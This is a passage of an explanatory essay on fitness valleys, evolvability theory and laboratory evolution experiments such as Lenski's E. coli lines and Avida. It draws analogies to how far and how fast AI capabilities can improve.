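The effect of one mutation often depends on which others are present, which biologists call epistasis. Without epistasis, the landscape would have only one peak, and a population five mutations away from it could acquire them in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders and improve at each step. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment by Daniel Weinreich and colleagues on five mutations that together make the bacterium *E. coli* highly resistant to an antibiotic. Weinreich's team built all 32 combinations and found that resistance rose at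 every step in only 18 of the 120 orders.

Now suppose that two mutations help only as a pair. The first alone reduces reproductive success by a fraction δ, and both together raise it by s. Each occurs with probability μ per birth, in a population of N organisms that reproduce without sex. About Nμ organisms per generation get the first mutation. Each one founds a family that dies out after about 1/δ births in total, each birth has a chance μ of adding the second mutation, and the resulting double mutant has a chance of about 2s of taking over. Multiplying these gives the rate of success per generation, so the average wait is

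T ≈ δ / (2Nμ²s)

This is the deep-valley case of a formula that *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2014) takes from *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009). With a million organisms, μ = 10⁻⁸, δ = 1% and s = 5%, the wait is a billion generations. Without a valley, a single mutation with the same 5% benefit would take about 1,000 generations. The valley multiplies the wait by δ/μ, which is a million here, and a second harmful step would multiply it by about a million again.

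Larger populations do not always cross sooner:

| Population | How it crosses | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The harmful mutation spreads to everyone by luck, and the second follows | About 400 million |
| 1,000 | The second mutation occurs in a small, dying family | About 1 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | The same, but with far more such families | About 1 billion |

Ochs and Desai found a similar pattern when a population could either cross a valley or take an immediately useful mutation that led to a dead end. Populations of intermediate size were most likely to take the dead end.

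Sex can help or hinder a population in crossing a fitness valley. According to *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher), a little shuffling of genes can speed up the crossing by up to several orders of magnitude, because it brings the two required mutations together. Frequent shuffling separates them again. In a large population where the first mutation does substantial harm, the wait then grows exponentially with population size, so in practice the population never crosses.

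Populations may be able to go round a fitness valley instead of crossing it. Suppose every genome of L letters has an independent, random fitness. DNA has four letters, so each genome has 3L neighbours that differ from it by one letter. The chance that a genome is a peak, meaning it is fitter than all its neighbours, is 1/(3L + 1). That is 1 in 16 for five letters and 1 in 3,001 for a thousand. A longer genome is therefore more likely to have a fitter neighbour, even though its landscape contains vastly more peaks in total.

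Measurements of real genes suggest that such routes matter. In a large landscape for one bacterial enzyme, researchers found many peaks, but uphill steps led to nearly all the high ones from the same very large set of starting points. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a population may not take an uphill route even when one exists, and that biologists have measured few landscapes in this much detail. Still, a rugged landscape evidently need not trap every population on a low peak.

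### Designs that evolution could not rebuild

The vertebrate eye is a better-known example of populations getting stuck. Light passes through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the cells that detect it, and the nerve fibres leave the eye through a gap in the retina, which causes a blind spot. Octopuses evolved their eyes separately, with the fibres behind the detectors, and have no blind spot. The vertebrate arrangement has some advantages, such as a rich blood supply next to the detectors, so biologists disagree about how bad it is. But no small mutation could turn the retina around, and a half-turned retina would be useless.

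The recurrent laryngeal nerve is harder to defend as good design. It carries signals from the brain to the voice box, but on the left side it goes down into the chest, loops under the aorta and comes back up. In a giraffe this detour is several metres long. In our fish-like ancestors the same nerve ran fairly directly past the gill arteries. As necks grew longer, each small lengthening of the nerve worked, whereas moving it to the other side of the artery would have required reorganizing how the embryo develops.

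Embryonic development also limits the variants available to selection. Nearly all mammals, including giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae. The genes that set this number also affect other parts of the early embryo, and human fetuses with an abnormal number often have other serious defects. Pleiotropic genes, which affect many traits, create similar constraints throughout the body. If a mutation has an independent 50% chance of harming each of ten other traits, the chance that it harms none of them is 1 in 1,024.

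As with the freely rotating wheel, each step has to help the animals that carry it survive and reproduce, or at least do them very little harm. Selection cannot preserve a worse design for its future usefulness.

### What makes a design easier to improve

The biologists Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued in 1996 that modularity is one answer to the problem of pleiotropy. A body is modular if most genes each affect one group of related traits and have little effect on other traits. Selection can then change the jaw without disturbing the heart.

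Accidental duplication of a gene also helps, because the original can keep working while the copy changes. Most mammals have two types of colour-detecting cell, but an ancestor of ours gained a third after a gene for a light-sensitive protein was copied. The gene ARHGAP11B, which enlarged the cortex of marmoset fetuses, also began as a partial copy of another gene.

Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart emphasised a third factor, robust core processes that adjust to their surroundings. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes how this works in a limb. The early limb contains precursors of only bone and the inner layer of skin. Other tissues then form around them in response to their signals, so a mutation that lengthens a bone doesn't need matching mutations for every muscle and nerve. In an experiment on fruit flies, changing the pathways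 that control eye development produced fairly complete eye-like structures on the wings, because the fly already had the instructions for building an eye and only needed a signal to use them there.

These features explain how small genetic changes can have large, orderly effects. This makes Yudkowsky's premise that a few changes transformed the ape brain more plausible, but it also suggests that those changes depended on a great deal of preparation by earlier evolution. Without similar preparation, a small change would probably achieve less.

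### Which targets are within reach

Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to define what selection can reach in general. The computer scientist Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. Imagine a cell that has to respond to n conditions, each of which is either on or off. For every combination x there is a best response, f(x), which is +1 or −1. The genome encodes a rule r that produces the actual response. Its performance is

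Perf(r) = average of f(x) × r(x)

A perfect rule scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Valiant calls a class of ideal rules evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to any rule in the class from any starting point. The population size, number of experiences and number of generations needed must grow like a power of n, such as n² or n³, and not like 2ⁿ.

Simple conjunctions, such as "respond only if conditions 1 and 4 are both on", are one evolvable class. Mutations can add, delete or swap a condition, which gives roughly n² possibilities at each step when there are n conditions to choose from. A partly correct rule gets partial credit, so selection can favor gradual improvements. Valiant's proof assumes that all combinations of conditions are equally common.

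Parity rules, such as "respond if an odd number of conditions 1, 3 and 4 are on", are not evolvable. A rule whose set of conditions is wrong by even one agrees with the right rule exactly half the time and scores 0. Selection therefore can't favor sets that are closer to the right one, and with 100 conditions there are about 10³⁰ possible sets.

Yet parity is easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives an equation about which conditions matter, and slightly more than 100 equations are usually enough to identify those conditions. Selection fails because it depends only on the total score.

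In 2008, Vitaly Feldman showed exactly how restrictive this is by proving that a class of functions is evolvable in Valiant's sense exactly when a learner could master it efficiently using only correlational statistical queries. Each query returns roughly how well a chosen function matches the target on average, and the learner gets no other information about the target. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, notes that these results attracted computer scientists but no biologists.

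The equivalence lets the mutation process be any efficient program, including one designed for the problem. Real mutations come from copying errors, so real evolution may reach much less than the equivalence implies. The theory also assumes a fixed target, but Valiant suggests that evolution as a whole succeeded by moving through a series of targets, with earlier stages and the environment bringing each one within reach.

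### Long climbs without valleys

Biologists usually assume that a population will at least reach a nearby local peak fairly soon. Kaznatcheev showed that this can be false.

Kaznatcheev's proofs use landscapes where one gene's best setting depends on the settings of others, so a climb may switch the same gene on and off many times. In 2019 he constructed a landscape of this kind with 120 genes that each have two versions. It has a single peak and no valleys to cross, but at one step per second, a population that always moves to its fittest neighbour would take longer than the age of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, to reach the peak. The path can be this long because there are about 10³⁶ possible genomes, and it passes through only a minute fraction of them.

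The earlier paper proves that this can happen even when each gene's contribution depends on only two other genes. On some of these landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. Other landscapes have a single peak that can be reached from anywhere by an uphill route with fewer steps than there are genes. Someone who knew the landscape could take that route, but a population that picks improvements at random will typically take vastly longer.

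These are worst cases on a landscape that never changes. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) shows that they cannot occur if the network of genes that can reverse each other's effects has no loops, because every uphill path is then short. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues found in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014) that the time adaptation takes grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence on many landscapes, even some with broad slopes towards the target. But nobody knows how common such landscapes are in nature, and Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real evolution from Kaznatcheev's models.

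The theorems weaken the common inference from anatomy that a trait which has stayed the same for a long time is at least at a local fitness peak. Kaznatcheev mentions the appendix and goose bumps, which seem to do some harm and little good. They could persist because a better design lies across a fitness valley that our ancestors never crossed, or because selection is still climbing toward one. If the second explanation is common, a trait's long stability doesn't show that it is at a peak, and the ceiling argument can't establish even that human brains are locally optimal.

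### Learning how to vary

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed landscape and blind mutations. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn* (2016) that evolution can learn from experience, because the way organisms develop is heritable. *Intelligent design without a creator*, from Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, gives a simple example. If the lengths of an animal's front and back legs vary independently, becoming taller takes several mutations, and the animal may be lopsided in between. If past selection has linked the legs, one mutation lengthens them all, so evolution no longer has to cross a valley of lopsided animals to reach taller ones.

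Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016) argue in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* that selection doesn't need foresight for this, just as a neural network doesn't need foresight to recognise a photograph it has never seen. Both can do well on new cases that share a structure with old ones.

In one simulation, organisms with 100 genes and 100 traits evolved on a landscape with many peaks. In one version, each gene controlled one trait, and evolution got stuck on a low peak in all 1,000 attempts. In the other, mutations could also change a network through which the genes influenced each other. Selection favoured connections between traits that worked well together because those connections brought an immediate benefit. Once this network had evolved, populations reached one of the two highest peaks from all 1,000 random starting points, because the connections had changed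 which bodies were one mutation apart.

The result depends on the landscape having a pattern to learn. Fitness in the simulation came from pairs of traits, so the many mediocre peaks contained information about the best ones, which they wouldn't on a random landscape. The simulation is good evidence that selection can improve evolvability without foresight, but it doesn't show how much this happened in our ancestors.

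Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, extends the comparison with learning to predict that organisms with more complex gene regulation should evolve more general solutions. Yeast should therefore cope better with new challenges than bacteria, and animals better than yeast. Frank bases this on the finding that very large neural networks do better on new examples than smaller ones, although statisticians used to expect a model with more parameters than data to memorise its examples and fail on new ones. The article presents no new data, and part of the theory relies on the tendency of gradient-based learning to find simple solutions, which selection might not have.

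### From genomes to neural networks

Gradient descent also takes small steps, so it could get stuck too. In practice, large networks rarely seem to end up in a bad local minimum, the equivalent of a low peak. The usual explanation resembles the one for long genomes. A point where the slope is zero is a minimum only if the error rises in every direction. If each of 100 directions had an independent, even chance of leading down, only about one such point in 10³⁰ would be a minimum. The directions in a real network are not independent, but researchers who train the same large network from different random starts usually get very similar final errors. Even Erden and Faltings (2025), who think AI needs a new design, accept in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that surplus parameters help gradient descent escape local minima.

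This is a reason not to infer from the giraffe's nerve that training will get trapped, but it applies only to the search for parameters. A network can reach a very low error on its training data and still lack an ability that the data never required. Flat landscapes are also a problem for gradient descent. If a parity rule involves many conditions, the average slope contains almost no information about which ones matter, so ordinary gradient descent struggles much as selection does. A programmer who suspects a parity rule can solve the equations directly, and so can an AI model that can write the program.

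Valleys are much less of an obstacle to engineers. In the worked case, the population had to wait for a second mutation to occur in a family that was dying out, but an engineer can make both changes together. One hundred possible changes form only 4,950 pairs, and most are not worth trying. Engineers can also keep working on a worse prototype for years. A few researchers continued to work on neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s, when rival methods were more useful for many tasks.

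Each new model can also be trained from scratch, with random parameters and a different architecture, so it need not inherit a flaw like the laryngeal nerve's detour. Discarding the earlier models wastes fairly little computation, by Pope's arithmetic.

But the people and equipment around the model do not start afresh. Today's AI chips are good at multiplying large grids of numbers, and a design that needs some other operation may run slowly on them. Sara Hooker called this the hardware lottery in 2020. If a new design needs half as much computation as a transformer but existing chips run it at a quarter of the speed, it will take twice as long to train and look like a failure. Developers have also spent years tuning software and training recipes for transformers, so the first rough version of a new idea has to compete with a mature design. A company that releases a new model every few months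 has little reason to accept worse results for a year.

So developers face valleys too, which take money and time to cross. They can cross them more easily than animals can because a company can fund a losing project with the profits from a successful one. Also, once one group succeeds, others can copy it, whereas a vertebrate cannot copy the octopus's retina. Lock-in of this kind can temporarily slow capability gains and make them more expensive, but it would be a permanent limit only if nobody ever had both the motive and the money to try something else.

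### Does AI need developmental biology?

Erden and Faltings argue that current AI has a more basic problem with evolvability. In their account, twentieth-century evolutionary theory explained how selection changes gene frequencies but treated the growth of the body as a black box. It therefore couldn't fully explain rapid change or the modular structure of organisms until developmental biology filled that gap. They think machine learning has the same gap, because it adjusts a large number of parameters with little internal structure, and that AI should fill it by borrowing the principles of development.

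The analogy is weak as an argument because a gap in an explanation differs from a defect in a machine. Biologists' neglect of embryos left the older theory incomplete, but it did not slow evolution. The case has to rest on the two defects that Erden and Faltings identify in neural networks.

If a neural network trains on one task and then only on another, its performance on the first drops sharply, because nothing in the second round of training rewards it for keeping the old skill. Evolution partly avoids this weakness through modularity and duplication. A network can still learn both tasks if it trains on them together or if developers mix old examples into the new training data. Erden and Faltings reply that storing and repeating old examples becomes impractical when a system keeps learning for a long time. That objection is serious for a household robot that has to learn continuously,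 but less so for a company that already stores its training data and can afford to reuse it.

Developers can also do something similar to gene duplication. They can copy a whole model and train the copy while the original stays in use, or freeze the original parameters and add a small set of new ones for a new task. Neither method produces what Erden and Faltings want, a single model that accumulates knowledge indefinitely.

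*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) draws the stronger conclusion that current methods face a significant barrier to expanding knowledge, because a model cannot learn from data that does not exist. This claim is already out of date in mathematics, where models that practise on checkable proofs generate useful data that nobody had written down. Erden also doubts that a data set of real-world interaction could soon match the internet in size. This is a better point, since a robot cannot practise physical tasks nearly as easily as a model can practise proofs.

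The second defect is that nobody can take a network apart and improve one piece, as an engineer would with an engine. This opacity makes AI systems harder to trust and repair, but it has not prevented large capability gains so far. Developers also get some modularity by connecting models to separate tools such as calculators and search engines. Gradient descent did leave the small picture-drawing networks tangled inside, which slightly supports the critique because a tangled network may be harder to build on.

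Erden and Faltings propose two learning systems based on developmental principles. Such a system would show that today's models are limited by a lack of evolvability only if it kept gaining skills at a scale where ordinary networks had stopped, even with retraining and all the other workarounds. Without that evidence, the critique explains well why improving AI is expensive but gives a much weaker reason to expect the improvement to end.

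## Evolution experiments in the laboratory and in software

Biologists can study whether improvement by selection comes to an end by breeding organisms that reproduce quickly, instead of relying on fossils. Most of evolution's innovations are hard to study because they happened in the distant past, as *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* notes. The history of life has also run only once, so it is hard to tell which outcomes were likely and which were lucky. In an experiment, researchers can start many identical populations from a known ancestor and count how many reach the same outcome. With microbes, they can also freeze samples during the experiment and later restart evolution from any of them.

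### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one strain. Apart from a few interruptions, researchers have moved 1% of each population into a fresh flask every day since. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold before they run out of sugar, which takes about 6.6 generations. Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that the experiment restarted at 82,000 generations in September 2025, after a period in Texas. Our ancestors took about two million years to go through that many generations.

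To measure fitness, the researchers mix an evolved population with a reference strain, let the two compete for the same sugar, and divide the evolved population's growth rate by the reference strain's. A fitness of 1.7 relative to the ancestor means that the evolved bacteria grow 70% faster.

As *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes, fitness rose in large steps for about 2,000 generations and then more and more slowly. It did not stop rising, although *Microbial Experimental Evolution* suggests that an evolutionary biologist of the late 1990s might have predicted that it would reach an optimum after a few thousand generations.

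A slowing curve may or may not be heading for a ceiling. In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two formulas to the first 50,000 generations. With w for fitness and t for generations, the best fits were

Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4,431)

Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The hyperbola levels off at 1.70, while the power law has no upper limit. The power law fitted the data much better. It also passed the harder test of predicting later measurements from earlier ones. When the team fitted both formulas to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later improvement about right, while the hyperbola consistently underestimated it.

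Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested the old formulas on 10,000 new generations, running more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations (*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, 2015).

| Generations | Gain predicted by hyperbola | Gain predicted by power law | Average gain observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
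| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The bacteria improved slightly more than even the power law predicted. The difference over the whole period is only marginally significant, and the apparent speed-up in the last 10,000 generations could easily be noise.

The power law has no upper limit, but the gains it predicts keep slowing. Twice as many generations raise fitness by only about 7%, and doubling fitness takes roughly 1,500 times as many generations. At the experiment's pace, bacteria that had evolved for 50,000 generations would need about 30,000 more years to double their fitness. The formula can't hold forever, because no cell can divide infinitely fast. But Lenski and colleagues note that even millions of generations ahead, it predicts growth rates that some bacteria already reach in ideal conditions.

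The bacteria in the experiment kept improving, though further gains took many more generations, where many biologists had expected improvement to stop. This weakens the ceiling argument, which assumes that long selection brings a trait close to the best attainable. If bacteria in constant conditions are still improving after 60,000 generations, there isn't much reason to assume that selection had perfected the human brain after 240,000, in far smaller populations and changing conditions.

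The prediction error of language models also falls roughly as a power of the computation used to train them. But many different processes produce a power law, so this similarity doesn't make the bacterial curve a forecast for AI, and an exponent for bacteria on glucose can't be carried over to neural networks.

### Why the gains shrink, and how to count them

Wiser and colleagues reproduced the power law with a simple model based mainly on two effects. Families of bacteria with different helpful mutations compete, so some good mutations lose out to better ones. A helpful mutation also benefits a bacterium less if it is already fit, which biologists call diminishing-returns epistasis.

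That explanation is plausible, but the curve alone is weak evidence for it. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve does little to distinguish between competing models, including models in which mutations do not affect each other. Gains would also slow if a population used up its biggest improvements first. Shorter experiments are even less informative. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* compared several models on yeast that had evolved for about 500 generations. The power law was generally the most probable, but the data could not reject any of the other models. Slowing progress on an AI benchmark is hard to interpret for the same reason, because the shape of the curve doesn't show whether ideas, data or something else is running short.

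In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues inserted DNA at more than 100,000 places in the genomes of ancestral and evolved bacteria and measured the effect of each insertion. In the ancestors, 0.9% of the insertions raised fitness by more than about 3%, compared with 0.5% after 50,000 generations. Some insertions that would have helped the ancestor harmed its descendants, and others became useful only later, so the set of possible improvements was not fixed. However, most insertions break a gene, so this method misses many of the ways a gene could improve.

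Which bacteria count as fitter can also depend on how fitness is calculated. The usual measure divides the growth of the evolved bacteria by the growth of their competitor, but one could subtract instead. Suppose strain A doubles 5 times in a day while its competitor doubles 4 times, and strain B doubles 6.5 times while its competitor doubles 5.4 times. B is ahead by subtraction (1.1 against 1), but A is ahead by division (1.25 against 1.20). Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated the results of Lenski's experiment both ways. The long-term trend was similar, but a different population was fittest overall on each measure. They also simulated a case where fitness levels off early on one measure and keeps rising on the other. Whether fitness has a ceiling can therefore depend on how it is measured. Similarly, the score on an AI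 benchmark that reports the percentage of correct answers cannot rise above 100%, even if the models keep getting better.

Fitness may not be a single number. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that five mutations that helped early in the experiment help by an amount that depends on how common they already are. Researchers had thought these mutations were beneficial in all circumstances. One of the five deletes the genes for digesting ribose, a sugar that the flasks don't contain, so the bacteria became fitter by losing an ability, which is close to the opposite of a capability gain in AI.

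### The population that evolved to eat citrate

After about 15 years, one population did gain the ability to eat citrate. The flasks contain plenty of citrate to keep iron available, but *E. coli* normally can't eat it when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations before that, no population could use it, although each had tested billions of mutations, according to the research abstract in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that this population was still the only one after 30 years, and Barrick reported the same at 80,000 generations.

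The ability to use citrate might have needed only a single very rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. To find out, Zachary Blount, who worked in Lenski's laboratory, restarted evolution from frozen samples taken throughout the population's history. If one rare mutation were enough, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to produce citrate users. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* reports that citrate users evolved much more often from the later samples in all three rounds of replays.

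Blount and colleagues later found the key mutation. *E. coli* has a gene for bringing citrate into the cell but keeps it switched off when oxygen is present. An accidental duplication put a copy next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. The new ability was weak at first, and further mutations improved it. Leon and colleagues conclude that the population also had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition subsided. Earlier, bacteria with more valuable mutations would probably have crowded out a weak citrate user.

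Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde, microbiologists at the University of Idaho, dispute that the evolution of citrate use depended on history. In 2016 their group changed the culture conditions and got bacteria to evolve citrate use much sooner. *The Scientist*'s *Week in Review* covered the result and mentioned that Minnich is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. More recently, in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde attributed the delay in Lenski's experiment to his choice of strain, which lacks a working copy of a gene important for citrate use. They think all twelve populations would quickly have evolved the ability if he had started with K-12, a common alternative.

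They may well be right about that, but it doesn't explain the replays, where early and late samples descended from the same strain and lived in the same conditions. And if one broken gene in the ancestor can delay an innovation by many years, that delay is itself an example of history making a difference.

Their objection is stronger against the conclusion that citrate use is extraordinarily improbable. Someone who saw only the standard experiment, in which one of twelve populations succeeded after 15 years, might conclude that. Yet citrate use evolves quickly in other conditions. Mills and colleagues suspect the same is true of the supposed hard steps in the history of life, though in the case of citrate use researchers could check.

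Lenski and colleagues also had to leave the citrate-using population out of their 2015 test of the power law, because the standard competition no longer works for bacteria with a second source of food. The smooth curve therefore omits the most important innovation in the experiment. Supporters of the argument for sudden gain could fairly say that a steady trend on a fixed test does not rule out an abrupt new ability that the test was not designed to measure. The case supports little more than that, since one new food is a very narrow gain and the experiment contains only one example.

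### Breeding animals that learn better

Unlike experiments on bacteria, which have no brains, breeding experiments on animals can provide direct evidence about the premise that selection has pushed cognition close to its limit. If brains were already as good as evolution could make them, artificial selection for better ones should fail.

In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (2013), Kotrschal and colleagues let pairs of guppies breed and then weighed the parents' brains. They started one set of lines from the offspring of parents with large brains for their body size, and another from the offspring of parents with small ones. After only two generations, relative brain size in the two sets differed by about 9%. The researchers then trained fish to tell two symbols from four for a food reward. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females, but males showed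 no such difference.

The larger brains came with smaller guts, especially in males, and fewer young. The smaller guts could have skewed the test, because hungrier fish might try harder for food. But when the team later compared feeding in the same lines, large-brained and small-brained fish were equally willing to eat, though the large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks.

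Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who helped develop the theory that large brains evolve in exchange for smaller guts, was cautious about applying the result to other species. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello suggested repeating the fish experiment with mammals such as mice, which might make a different trade-off for larger brains.

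In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) selected flies for their ability to learn. They gave the flies two fruit jellies, one laced with bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered both jellies without quinine and favoured the eggs of flies that still avoided the one that had been bitter. They changed which fruit was bitter between generations, so an inborn dislike of one fruit would not help. From about the fifteenth generation, the flies were markedly better at avoiding the jelly that had been bitter. They learned faster and remembered for longer, and the improvement carried over to jellies new to the experiment.

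This improvement also had a drawback. Mery and Kawecki reported in 2003 that when larvae from the improved lines had to compete for scarce food, fewer survived than larvae from unselected lines.

These experiments are good evidence against the ceiling argument. Flies have had to find food and places to lay eggs for tens of millions of years, and learning presumably helped them. Yet their learning was well short of what their genes allowed, and fifteen generations were enough to improve it. Selection seems to have stopped because the drawbacks of better learning began to outweigh the benefits, as in the earlier model of brain size, and not because further improvement was impossible. Those drawbacks, such as a smaller gut or starving larvae, have no obvious counterpart in a machine.

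These experiments don't show how far the improvement could go. In so few generations, breeders mostly reshuffle gene variants that the population already has, and gains of this kind usually run out unless new mutations arise. The tests also measure narrow skills, such as whether guppies can count to four for food or flies can avoid a bitter jelly, so they can't show whether selection would improve general reasoning in the same way.

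### Selection for useful mutations

Theory suggests that selection can also improve the supply of variation, without any foresight. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) demonstrated this in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. For about three years, the researchers required lineages to switch back and forth between making cellulose and not making it. Each switch needed a new mutation. If a lineage failed to produce the required type in time, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a successful one.

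That rule distinguishes the experiment from Lenski's. Individual bacteria gain nothing from being able to mutate usefully later, but a lineage whose members mutate usefully survives the next change, so selection among lineages can favour this ability.

At first the bacteria switched through mutations in many different genes. Eventually one lineage acquired a stretch of repeated DNA in a gene that affects cellulose production. Cells often slip when they copy repeats, adding or dropping one, and here a slip turned cellulose production on or off. The mutation rate at that spot rose up to 10,000-fold, so the lineage could switch almost at once. Some disease-causing bacteria have similar stretches of DNA, which help them evade the immune system.

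The finding is evidence that the speed of evolution is not fixed. In the formula for crossing a fitness valley, the waiting time depends on the mutation rate μ, and selection among lineages can raise μ specifically where a higher rate is useful. Similarly, AI developers keep the research methods that have produced good models and drop the rest. Some also use a language model to suggest changes to a program, which biases the "mutations" towards sensible ones from the start.

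But this lineage became good at returning to two states that its ancestors had already visited many times, and it had no advantage in finding anything new. The result also took three years and a great many discarded lineages, and only one lineage evolved this particular mechanism. It is evidence that a search can become faster at returning to earlier solutions, which is useful, but the open question about AI is how quickly a search can find new ones.

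### From single cells to clusters

The first steps toward multicellular life, a larger kind of innovation, are also easier than they look. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff and colleagues (2012) grew ten populations of single-celled yeast in test tubes. Each day they let the cells settle and transferred only those that sank fastest, which favored clumps over single cells. Within 60 days, snowflake-shaped clusters had taken over all ten populations. The cells in a cluster stay attached after dividing, and the cluster reproduces when a branch breaks off. The cells therefore reproduce as parts of a larger unit, which is at least the beginning of a major transition in the modern sense.

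Clusters evolved in all ten yeast populations, which is strong evidence that this beginning was not luck for yeast in a test tube. Critics pointed out that yeast may have had multicellular ancestors, so the experiment might have revived an old ability. Ratcliff's team then tried a single-celled alga that probably had no multicellular ancestors, and clusters evolved in one population out of ten. The starting point evidently matters here, as it does with citrate.

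Later results from the experiment illustrate how a limit can come from outside the design. Bozdag and colleagues (2023) kept snowflake yeast under selection for 600 days. Lines that did not use oxygen evolved clusters large enough to see with the naked eye, about 20,000 times the size of the early ones. Lines that depended on oxygen stayed small, because the cells in the middle of a large cluster would have been starved of it. Both groups were the same kind of yeast under the same selection, but they had very different limits because their cells got energy in different ways.

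The speed with which yeast cells evolved to live in clusters is some evidence against counting the origin of multicellularity as a hard step, though a clump of yeast is still very far from an animal with a nervous system. The result is less useful for forecasting AI. The researchers selected for sinking, and a cluster that sinks well is no better at processing information than a single cell. We therefore can't infer from this result whether a group of AI systems would be more capable than its members.

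### Rewards for intermediate steps in Avida

In software, researchers can record every mutation and rerun evolution with a different rule. In the program Avida, short pieces of code copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how something complicated can evolve in small steps.

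The researchers' target was EQU, an operation that compares two strings of 0s and 1s and marks the positions where they agree. The programs' only logical operation was NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Building EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement, plus instructions to move the strings around. The researchers gave programs extra processing time for performing EQU, and smaller amounts for performing eight simpler operations.

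With all the rewards in place, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50. The populations in the second group tried more variants on average, about 21 million each against 12 million, because their programs stayed shorter and copied themselves faster, but the extra search did not make up for the lack of useful intermediate stages.

No single intermediate stage was essential, however. EQU still evolved in some populations whichever one of the simpler operations the researchers stopped rewarding. In one lineage that they traced step by step, the mutation just before EQU appeared had cut fitness by more than half, yet EQU did not work without it. The lineage crossed this fitness valley before the organism carrying the harmful mutation died, much as the theory allows for large populations.

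Of these experiments, Avida has the clearest lesson for AI training. Whether a search finds a complicated ability within a given time can depend almost entirely on whether simpler abilities are rewarded along the way. Learning to predict text resembles the Avida runs in which every ability was rewarded, because a model that has learned only spelling or grammar already makes fewer errors than one that has learned neither. Training on a long task with a single pass or fail at the end is more like rewarding EQU alone. But a model that has already learned a lot from text is in a much better position than a random program, because it may occasionally succeed at the long task.

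There are reasons not to rely on these numbers. Zero successes in 50 runs of limited length means that EQU was unlikely to evolve in that time, not that it was unreachable. The researchers also knew which function they wanted and chose rewards that led towards it, while AI developers often don't know which simpler skills lead to the ability they want. The settings of a software experiment can also change what evolves. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became rarer as the networks evolved, because the mutation rate was so high that robust designs had an advantage. Couce and colleagues saw no consistent trend of this kind in Lenski's bacteria.

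### Evolved starting weights

Animals are born with brains that evolution has prepared for learning, while engineers often start a neural network with random numbers. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated what this preparation might do. They bred networks on a small task, matching items such as a canary or an oak to properties such as flying or having bark. Each generation went as follows:

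1. Take a population of networks with slightly different starting weights, the parameters they have before any learning.
2. Train each one briefly by gradient descent and score it.
3. Choose the best scorers, but discard what they learned.
4. Make the next generation from their original starting weights, with small random changes.

Selection therefore acts on how well a network learns, not on how well it performs before training. Before training, the evolved networks were useless at the task, and their error did not fall over 4,000 generations. But they became much faster to train. A network with random starting weights needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy, while one from the last generation needed 148.

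Ordinary networks first learn to separate plants from animals, then birds from fish, and only then a robin from a canary. The evolved networks also differed in that they learned the distinctions at all these levels at about the same time.

The reviewers whose reports eLife published with *Evolution imposes an inductive bias* were interested but not convinced that selection explained the results. One asked for a comparison in which networks go through the same cycles of brief training and random change without selection. The same reviewer found it implausible that a genome could pass on every weight in a network, and thought it would be fairer to evolve networks on many tasks and then test them on a new one. The other reviewer pointed out that earlier work had used nearly the same method, and suspected that the evolved networks simply pushed all the items far apart, which would make this particular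 task easier without improving their general ability to learn.

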